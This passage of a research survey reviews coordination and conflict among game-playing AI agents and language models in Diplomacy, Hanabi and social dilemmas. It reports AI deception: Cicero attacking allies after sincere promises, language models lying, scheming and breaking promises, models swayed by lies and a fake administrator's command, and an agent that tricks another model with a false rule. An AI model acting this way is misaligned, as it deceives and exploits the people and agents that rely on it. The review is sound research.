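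Albatross applies the same method to common-interest games and games of pure conflict but trains separate networks for each game, so only the method transfers. Mahlau and colleagues tested no social dilemmas, and Albatross can't run on Melting Pot because it needs to simulate moves to plan ahead. Its model of other players may also cause problems in social dilemmas, because it estimates how well they pursue their goals but assumes what those goals are. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff, so the model predicts that a player will cooperate at most half the time, whatever the value of τ. The best fit for a partner that always cooperated would be τ = 0, so Albatross would mistake an altruist for a random player.

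Rational Policy Gradient adapts a method in the other direction, from conflict to common interest. In games of pure conflict, researchers can make an agent robust by training it against an adversary that looks for its weaknesses. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* why this fails when players share a reward. The adversary can lower the agent's score most easily by sabotaging the task. Suppose that either person in a corridor could also block it, and that both would then lose 1 point. The adversary would always block, and the agent would learn nothing because it would lose the point whichever side it chose.

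Their solution requires the adversary's policy to be the best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out blocking, which is never a best response, but allows keeping left, which is the best response to someone who keeps left. The worst the adversary can then do is pick the side the agent doesn't expect, so the agent learns to choose each side half the time. To enforce the requirement, the method trains the adversary to maximize its reward with a helper called a manipulator, which learns to behave in ways that make the adversary a difficult partner for the agent.

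Lauffer and colleagues also used the method to train agents with deliberately different strategies. In a small Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with an earlier technique scored 240 in self-play but 1.25 in cross-play, because they blocked the plate dispenser whenever they had an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with the new requirement scored 240 in both.

The evidence for mixed-motive games comes from a few payoff tables. In a version of Bach or Stravinsky with a third option that costs both players a point, ordinary adversarial training chooses that option, while the new method divides its choices evenly between the two concerts. In Chicken, the requirement makes no difference. Driving straight is the best response to someone who swerves, so the adversary always drives straight and the agent learns always to swerve. The agent avoids crashes, but it also gives way to drivers who would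 have swerved for it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only best response is to defect, so the method would supply only partners who defect. An agent trained with them would be hard to exploit, but it would have no experience with partners who cooperate.

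## What Diplomacy agents show

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players need allies to make progress, although only one can win. None of the agents discussed here trained on a common-interest game first, so they provide no evidence of direct transfer. They can still show whether the difficulties known from Hanabi reappear when interests conflict, and whether the same remedies help. If the remedies do help, that would be method transfer.

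### Why rivals have to coordinate

Each player controls one of the great powers of Europe in 1901. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Players start with three or four units each. Every turn, they secretly write orders for all their units, then reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's.

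In Diplomacy, a single unit can't dislodge a single defender, so most attacks need support. A support order works only if it exactly matches the order it supports. Two allies attacking a third player therefore have to agree on where to attack, who moves and who supports. If both order support, neither attacks. They have the same problem as two people trying to pass each other in a corridor, but with many more options.

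In the standard game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but no rule makes their promises binding. Carter (2026), in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, describes a seven-person game in a London café in which alliances form and collapse from one turn to the next. Carter adds that serious players believe the best of them can win without lying. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

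Many games end in a draw. A common rule then gives each player a score equal to the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the players as a group can't gain anything. But any two of them can gain at the expense of the rest. Suppose six players hold five centres each and the seventh holds four. Players A and B then join forces to eliminate a neighbour with five centres:

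| Stage | Centres held by A and B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alliance | 5 and 5 | 15% | 15% |
| After eliminating the neighbour | 8 and 7 | 31% | 24% |
| After A takes three centres from B | 11 and 4 | 53% | 7% |

A and B must coordinate to reach the second row. They also have a bargaining problem, because each would prefer to be the one with eight centres. Once they succeed, A is strongly tempted to attack B, and B is just as tempted to attack first.

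### The same map with two players and with seven

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA uses one neural network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, plays according to it and trains both networks on the result. To find good orders that the first network misses, DORA randomly changes the orders of neighbouring units and keeps the best combination.

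Bakhtin and colleagues first tried this on a two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules but is a game of pure conflict. DORA played it far better than the leading human players. In 26 official games, it won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. The human players had been allowed unlimited practice against it.

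DORA did not have the same success in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it by placing one agent among six copies of another, so that an agent as good as the others would average one-seventh, or 14.3%. Three of the agents had learned from human games. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot improves on imitation by looking one turn ahead. The third began with networks trained on human games and improved by self-play, but during training it considered only moves that the original human-trained network proposed. The scores are percentages:

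| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-started self-play | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

A lone DORA among DipNets scored above average, but a lone SearchBot among DipNets scored more than twice as much as DORA did. Among SearchBots, a lone DORA scored below average. But a lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored almost nothing, so DORA had learned the game, and it plays well with agents that share its habits.

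Those habits differ even between training runs. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA from a different random seed, a lone agent from one run scored only 7.5% among six from the other, and 3.2% with the runs reversed. Self-play agents in Hanabi fail similarly when paired across runs, because each run settles on its own conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues explain the Diplomacy result in a similar way. An agent that expects one ally to attack and the other to support will fail to match the orders of players who all expect the reverse.

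The two-player result helps explain why the problem arises. In a balanced two-player game of pure conflict, a player that follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so DORA didn't need to know its opponent's habits. With seven players it needs allies, and an equilibrium strategy no longer has that guarantee. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment because the map, rules and learning method stayed nearly the same, but five extra players also make the game larger and harder to learn.

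A low score is harder to interpret in Diplomacy than in Hanabi, where both partners lose if they misunderstand each other. In Diplomacy, the other six players gain whatever the outsider loses. DORA may have failed to coordinate with potential allies, or its neighbours may have found its moves easy to exploit. Researchers could separate these explanations by counting how often DORA's support orders matched another player's move and how often its neighbours attacked it.

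DORA encountered conflict in every training game but still did poorly with unfamiliar players, so experience of conflict isn't enough for an agent to play well with strangers. DORA is in some ways the opposite of the prosocial agents in Melting Pot, which had practised cooperation but had never encountered a defector.

The remedies from Hanabi may not work in Diplomacy. Other-Play relies on symmetries, and the map of Europe has hardly any. Off-belief learning guarantees a single solution only when players take turns, but Diplomacy players move simultaneously. The researchers who made progress used records of games played by humans instead.

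### Planning that stays close to human play

A network that imitates people learns their conventions, but it often plays worse than the people it learned from. Search makes it stronger, but tends to lead it towards moves that people don't expect. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two in a method called piKL. The agent looks for moves that earn a high reward, but pays a penalty for departing from the imitation network. If τ is the imitation policy and π is the agent's own, it maximises

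u(π) − α D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the agent's expected reward, given how the others play. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)]

The penalty is zero when the two policies are identical, and the weight α sets its size. Jacob and colleagues write this weight as λ, but it is unrelated to the incentive weight. It affects how the agent plays, not whose score the agent tries to increase.

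If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/α), where τ(a) is the probability that people choose the action and Q(a) is its expected reward. Suppose that people in some position choose order X 90% of the time and order Y 10% of the time, and that Y would raise the agent's final score by one percentage point. With α at 0.1, the agent still chooses X 89% of the time. At 0.01 it chooses X 77% of the time, and at 0.001 it almost never does. If Y raised the agent's score by ten percentage points, the agent would nearly always choose Y even with α at 0.01.

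A piKL agent follows human habits when several moves are about equally good, as is usual with conventions, and departs from them when it has enough to gain. Other-Play also gives agents a way to choose among equally good options, but they choose one that strangers could work out for themselves, while a piKL agent chooses the one people already use.

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues tested piKL against six copies of the imitation network. With α at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With α at 0.001, which gave it a mild preference for human moves, it scored about 5% higher than search without that preference and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. DORA, by comparison, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

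### Diplodocus against people

A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented an agent called Diplodocus. Its training kept most of DORA's procedure but replaced the equilibrium calculation with a version of piKL. When Diplodocus plans, it draws a value of α for each player at random, because how closely that player follows human habits is unknown. It then chooses its own move with a very low α. In effect, it looks for the best response to players who behave somewhat like people.

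Bakhtin and colleagues organised a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which allow for the strength of the opponents, and covers the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error:

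| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different values of α. BRBot learned a best response to an imitation of human play, much as some Hanabi agents do. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot was much larger in games among AI agents, where its two versions scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%.

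The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is easier to trust. It is nearly three standard errors wide, and the two agents were trained in similar ways, except that Diplodocus also learned from human games. Those games contain conventions about who attacks and who supports, but they also record when people trust a neighbour, how they respond to an attack and when they turn on an ally. The tournament can't show how much of the improvement came from better coordination and how much from better judgement about conflict.

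Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to assess the agents from their moves, without telling them which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three chose a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Three opinions are not much evidence, but they suggest that Diplodocus's score did not come from betraying its allies.

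### The same method in Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues had already tried piKL in Hanabi, where it raised scores considerably and predicted human moves at least as well as imitation. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed piKL into a method called piKL3 and tested it with people.

They trained a network to imitate human players, using about 240,000 two-player games from an online site. They then used piKL with several values of α to produce stronger versions of this network, which represent people at different skill levels. They trained an agent to respond well to these simulated partners, with a small penalty for moves that people would rarely make. During play, the agent also looks ahead to avoid serious mistakes when a partner does something unfamiliar.

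Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people, who each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with a best response to plain imitation. The players did not know which partner they had, and a team that lost all its lives scored zero. The average scores were:

| Players | With a human expert | With a best response to imitation | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
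| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The standard errors for all 56 players are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. Experts did best with each other, probably because they follow a few well-known sets of conventions. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the other agent. That difference also fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.097).

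A planning method that worked in chess, Go and Diplomacy also worked in a common-interest game, with new agents trained for each game. This is method transfer, but in the opposite direction from the one most coordination research would need. However, Jacob and colleagues included Hanabi in their original paper, so the method was never designed only for conflict.

The method needed one change, in how the agent chooses its actions. In Diplomacy, an agent has to vary its moves because rivals can prepare for a predictable attack. In Hanabi, being predictable helps the partner, and Hu and colleagues report that choosing the highest-rated action every time works better. An agent moved directly from Hanabi to Diplomacy might remain predictable and so be easy to attack.

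With human partners, piKL did not significantly outperform a best response to imitation in either game. The results therefore support learning from human data more strongly than they support piKL, since in both games agents that learned from people's games could play with unfamiliar people whether or not they used piKL.

### Cicero and what its messages achieved

Diplodocus can't talk to its allies, but Meta's Cicero plays the full game, in which players exchange messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). It combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers from its conversations what the other players believe and intend, plans its moves accordingly, and writes messages that help carry out the plan.

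Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played at least two games.

Cicero's developers wanted it to be largely honest, so they had its language model write messages that fitted the moves Cicero was planning at the time for itself and the recipient. But Cicero could change its plan after sending a message, so it could sincerely promise to support an ally and then attack that ally on a later turn. Its messages reflected its current intentions but did not commit it to keeping them. This matters in Diplomacy, where an ally needs to know whether a promise will last, but hardly matters in Hanabi, where a player has no reason to abandon a plan its partner is relying on unless a new one is better for both.

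Researchers disagree about how much Cicero's messages contributed to its wins. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) re-examined Cicero's play. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025), that study found that Cicero won mainly because of better strategy rather than good communication.

The results for Diplodocus make this plausible. It averaged 27%, which left the six other players with 73%, or about 12% each. Diplodocus therefore also scored more than twice as much as the people it played, and it sent no messages. The comparison is rough because the two agents met different groups of players under different rules, but it shows that a result like Cicero's is possible through moves alone.

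Cicero may still have relied on cooperation to win, since even an agent without messages has to find allies and match its orders to theirs, and good strategy in Diplomacy includes knowing when an alliance is worthwhile. But Cicero's human trial gives little evidence that it was good at persuading people or winning their trust. To measure that, researchers could have Cicero play people from the same league with its messages switched on in some games and off in others.

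### Agreements, breaches and punishment

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues studied promises more directly in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). Their agents negotiated by proposing contracts rather than using ordinary language. Each contract limited the moves two players could make in the coming turn, and agents used simulations to judge whether it would benefit them. Agents that could make contracts did better than agents that couldn't, as long as everyone kept them.

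The researchers then introduced agents that broke agreements when they expected to gain from it. These agents did better than the honest ones, which still planned as if their partners would keep their word. This resembles the prediction that agents trained on shared rewards will be too trusting, although here the designers had built in the trust.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with them. Others changed their goals and tried to lower the offender's score. Both responses reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, but punishment reduced it much more. Agents that learned when to break agreements then kept nearly all of them, but occasionally broke one late in the game, when the others had little chance to retaliate.

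The earlier example with players A and B shows how punishment changes the incentives. Player A raises its score from 31% to 53% by attacking B. If B and its neighbours respond by taking five centres from A, leaving A and four others with six each and the last player with four, A's score falls to 18%. Betraying B therefore raises A's expected score only if the chance of this response is below about 63%.

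Kramár and colleagues' results fit the argument that agents learn understanding and communication from common-interest games, but not commitment. They also show that designers can add commitment without making agents suspicious of everyone, because an agent that punishes breaches can still trust players that keep their word.

### Language models at the board

Language models can play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy and colleagues built software that describes the board in text, lets each model send private and public messages, and lists the legal moves. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score adds up the years that a model survives, the centres it holds at the end and, if it wins, the number of years remaining:

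| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to separate the top models, and stronger models have since replaced all of them. Scores also depended heavily on the instructions. Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France with prompts that called for aggressive play, up from three out of ten before. A low score may therefore reflect a cautious reading of the task more than a lack of strategic skill.

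The models also differed in how they treated allies. According to Every, which launched the project, some models lied outright, o3 schemed against the others, and Claude often chose peace over victory. Duffy and colleagues' measurements partly support this account. Most models increasingly rated the other players as enemies as they gained centres, with Claude Opus 4 the exception. But o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army.

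Those good relations may have held o3 back. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, compared with an insignificant 0.65 when the models could talk. They suggest that o3 had been reluctant to attack players it had made agreements with. If so, o3 treated allies much better here than in Yadav and colleagues' game, where it withheld information from copies of itself even though they all shared a goal. Willingness to cooperate seems to depend on the situation as well as the model.

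To find out how often models betray their allies, Duffy and colleagues followed the promises that four of them made as France, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises and another checked them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises, the lowest rate, and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, the highest. The rates varied greatly with the kind of promise:

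| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models keep promises that require little of them and break those that would limit their freedom, but a simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires an order that exactly matches another player's. Language models often get such orders wrong, and between 6% and 14% of all their orders were invalid. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the figures include mistakes as well as betrayals. The judging was also imperfect, since repeated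 checks of 50 messages agreed 84% of the time.

The best evidence of real betrayal is that Kimi K2 broke nearly half of its non-aggression promises, which it could have kept just by attacking someone else. For other kinds of promise, researchers could use the software to replay a single turn many times, both with the usual instructions and with the model told to value its ally's score as highly as its own. Promises that it still broke in the second case would mostly be mistakes, so researchers could estimate how often it chose to betray by subtracting the second rate of broken promises from the first.

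The models could also be manipulated. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues put a model in charge of Turkey, which every other player regarded as an enemy, and told it to improve relations using a particular approach. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command shifted the other players' attitudes more than twice as far as the best of these. The other players were all copies of Mistral Small, a weak model, so stronger models may be harder to fool.

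These results don't show whether models that coordinate well in common-interest games also do well in Diplomacy. The Diplomacy scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking based on people's preferences, so a model that is good at both Hanabi and Diplomacy might just be better overall. Researchers looking for a link between the two abilities would have to control for general ability, and could start with SPIN-Bench, a collection that includes both games.

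## Language models in teamwork and in conflicts of interest

Five language models have played both Hanabi and Diplomacy in SPIN-Bench, which allows a rough first test for correlated ability. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, tested Hanabi in teams of two to five and Diplomacy in a four-agent version, with and without messages. They also gave the models planning puzzles that involve no other player. In the table, the Hanabi score is the average over the four team sizes, and the Diplomacy score is the number of supply centres at the end of the game:

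| Model | Puzzles solved | Hanabi | Diplomacy, no messages | Diplomacy, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 58.6% | 15.1 | 17 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 11.6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5.6% | 5.5 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 5.2 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.2% | 3.0 | 0 | 5 |

Without messages, the five models rank almost identically in the two games, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orderings would match at least this closely. With messages, the correlation falls to 0.3.

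General ability explains the match at least as well as any social skill. The models rank in exactly the same order on the puzzles as in Diplomacy without messages, and the puzzles' correlation with Diplomacy with messages is 0.6, twice Hanabi's. A model's skill at planning alone therefore predicts its Diplomacy result better than its skill at teamwork does.

The Hanabi scores are also uncertain. Ramesh and colleagues note that SPIN-Bench does not report the number of games or the random seeds. SPIN-Bench gives DeepSeek-R1 a two-player score of 6, while their own test with a simple prompt gave 14.2. Using the higher score would leave DeepSeek-R1 in second place. But GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are only a quarter of a point apart, and swapping their ranks would raise the two correlations to 1 and 0.6, so these five old models are too few to settle the matter.

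The drop in o1's Diplomacy score is harder to attribute to a lack of skill. Other players accepted 67% of its proposals, the highest rate of any model, and it sent about nine peaceful messages for each hostile one. Yao and colleagues suggest that negotiation disrupted its planning. But its attacks succeeded 83% of the time when it could talk, up from 44% when it couldn't, which fits better with o1 attacking less often and choosing its targets more carefully. Duffy and colleagues suspected something similar of o3, which seemed reluctant to attack players it had made agreements with.

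### Similar coordination, different cooperation

Affonso's comparison of 25 models separates the two abilities more clearly. The models coordinated at fairly similar rates, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cooperation games included several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of the public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The small differences in coordination can't easily explain such large differences in cooperation, but they also make any correlation between the two hard to detect.

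The models didn't all face the same opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. This difference doesn't explain the gap in cooperation, which remains when the other player's last move is the same. When the other player had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. After a defection, the rates were 4.5% and 1.0%.

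Behaviour in the last round gives some evidence about the models' willingness to cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Both models can sustain cooperation, but Gemini 3 Pro stops when cooperating no longer benefits it. Affonso notes that Claude may simply not have applied the argument for defecting in the last round.

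Newer models are not consistently more cooperative. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. Within a generation, larger models seem to cooperate more. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano, and the larger Claude models cooperated much more than the small ones. Willingness to cooperate is therefore partly linked to capability, but a developer's training can apparently outweigh the effect of general progress.

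Earlier research also found weaknesses in coordination. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues) as evidence that such models are fragile in coordination games. The cited paper first appeared in 2023, so the models in it are now old.

A model can also seem cooperative because it plays badly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. The five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, but its written reasoning suggests that this wasn't always generosity. It sometimes wrote that defecting was dominant, then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

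GPT-4o also did poorly in the stag hunt. A model that chose at random would produce both results, because it would look generous in a dilemma and incompetent in a coordination game. A negative correlation between the two kinds of game could therefore come from noise rather than a trade-off between teamwork and self-interest.

### Whether reasoning makes models free-ride

Models that reason at length before answering do better at most tasks, but several experiments in 2025 suggested that they contribute less to a group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and was split equally among the copies, regardless of how much each had contributed.

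If all seven copies share one pool, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor and about 1.37 to the other six together. A self-interested copy therefore loses by contributing. A copy that gives weight λ to each of the others' scores should contribute if 0.23 + 1.37λ is more than 1, or λ is above about 0.56. Each round, the copies could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without that option, so a contribution might bring later benefits.

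| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one, but the models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and the results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from a single run each. o3-mini also contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort, whereas the general pattern would suggest a decrease.

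*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) offers a better comparison because it varies the amount of reasoning within one model. GPT-4o played a single round of a public goods game in a group of four. It cooperated much less when prompted to reason step by step, and also less when it reconsidered its decision. This is stronger evidence that reasoning itself can reduce giving, at least in a game with no future rounds.

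By 2026, the difference between models with and without explicit reasoning had largely disappeared in one-shot games, because those without it had also stopped cooperating. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash consistently defected with or without reasoning. They speculate that this is because developers now train all models on text from reasoning models. The instructions may also have contributed, since Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal.

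A model that defects in a single round may still cooperate in a repeated game. In a repeated game in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 averaged a cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini in repeated games and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

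Tewolde and colleagues measured how far different arrangements could restore cooperation among self-interested models. On their scale, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round, no help | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past moves | 0.32 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
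| A mediator that can act for the players who choose to use it | 0.70 |
| Contracts that set payments for particular actions | 0.80 |

The models usually justified their decisions by their own interests or by strategic reasoning, so the table fits the view that models can cooperate and do so when it raises their own score. Self-interest supported cooperation once the rules made it worthwhile. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, payoffs rose almost to 1 with repeated rounds, mediators or contracts.

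The low figure for changing partners is a worse sign for cooperation with strangers. The models had the information they needed to identify good partners but used it poorly. Seeing more of a partner's history, including how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the payoff to 0.23. The models also cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record yet.

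### Persuasion and punishment among strangers

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to the Melting Pot contest, held at the NeurIPS 2024 conference. The contest measured how well language model agents found and used opportunities for mutual gain with various unfamiliar partners. The agents interacted in ordinary language, in simulations that were less abstract than Melting Pot's and ranged from negotiations to collective action problems.

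The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Common-interest games give little practice in either. The contest didn't compare agents with different training, so we can't conclude from it that training in teamwork explains these weaknesses.

Models in the public goods game also seemed reluctant to enforce norms. The people in the original experiment punished each other 1.66 times for every reward they gave, but all the models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' version gave more rewards than punishments. Llama 3.3 70B punished about once for every 17 rewards. It still contributed as much as people did, so a group of identical, generous copies didn't need punishment, but a free-rider who joined that group would have faced little resistance.

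### Training for oneself and for the pair

Piche and colleagues come closest to testing direct transfer in language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players are each dealt rock, paper or scissors and then divide ten coins. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Neither knows the other's hand, so they exchange messages before each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims.

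The pair earns most if both players report their hands honestly and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins. Each player then averages 50 points over many rounds. If both always claim all ten coins, they receive five each and average 27.5 points.

Piche and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward (λ = 0) and others on the pair's total (λ = 1). They trained a third group with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes account of how each agent's actions affect its partner. When the agent has done well in recent rounds, the method strengthens actions that help the partner, and when the agent has done badly, it weakens them. The agent can therefore learn to return good treatment and punish bad treatment. The average scores per round were:

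| Training | With its own kind | With agents trained on their own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Pair's total | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The agents trained on the pair's total did almost perfectly together but lost heavily to self-interested partners, who averaged 50.6 points against them. An agent that shared honestly, claiming every coin when it had the winning hand and none otherwise, would have averaged 25 against a partner that always claimed all ten. The agents trained on the pair's total scored even less.

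This is direct transfer, and it supports the view that shared rewards leave agents unprepared for conflict. But the result has the same limits as the Melting Pot result for prosocial agents, because these agents had no explicit sign that their partner's aims differed from their own and had never practised with strangers.

Training each model on its own reward caused a different problem. The researchers did this with models from several families on three social dilemmas, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started more cooperative than pure self-interest would predict, but drifted towards defection as training continued. A cooperative habit from earlier training can therefore disappear quickly when the reward no longer supports it.

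Newer and larger models were also vulnerable. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 Nano had a similar outcome. Both models are now well behind the best, and stronger ones may be harder to fool. A selfish agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead, because cooperation earned it more.

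The experiment also tested a method related to one from common-interest games. During Advantage Alignment training, agents sometimes played against saved copies of their earlier selves, much as agents in Fictitious Co-Play train with saved partners. In a second game, where players divide hats, books and balls without talking, removing the saved copies lowered the average score from 111 to 83, about what two greedy agents earn. But when the researchers kept the saved copies and removed the part of Advantage Alignment that responds to the partner's gains, every run ended in greedy play. This is limited transfer of the method, since varied partners helped agents learn reciprocity only when the training rule already favoured it.

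Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split failed.

### Claude as teammate and rival

In August 2026 Anthropic reported experiments in which several of the same Claude models worked on shared projects and pursued conflicting goals. In one experiment, 10 to 80 copies of a model had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together, using a forum and a shared code repository. The copies had a common goal, but the work was hard to divide because a change to one part of the program could break another.

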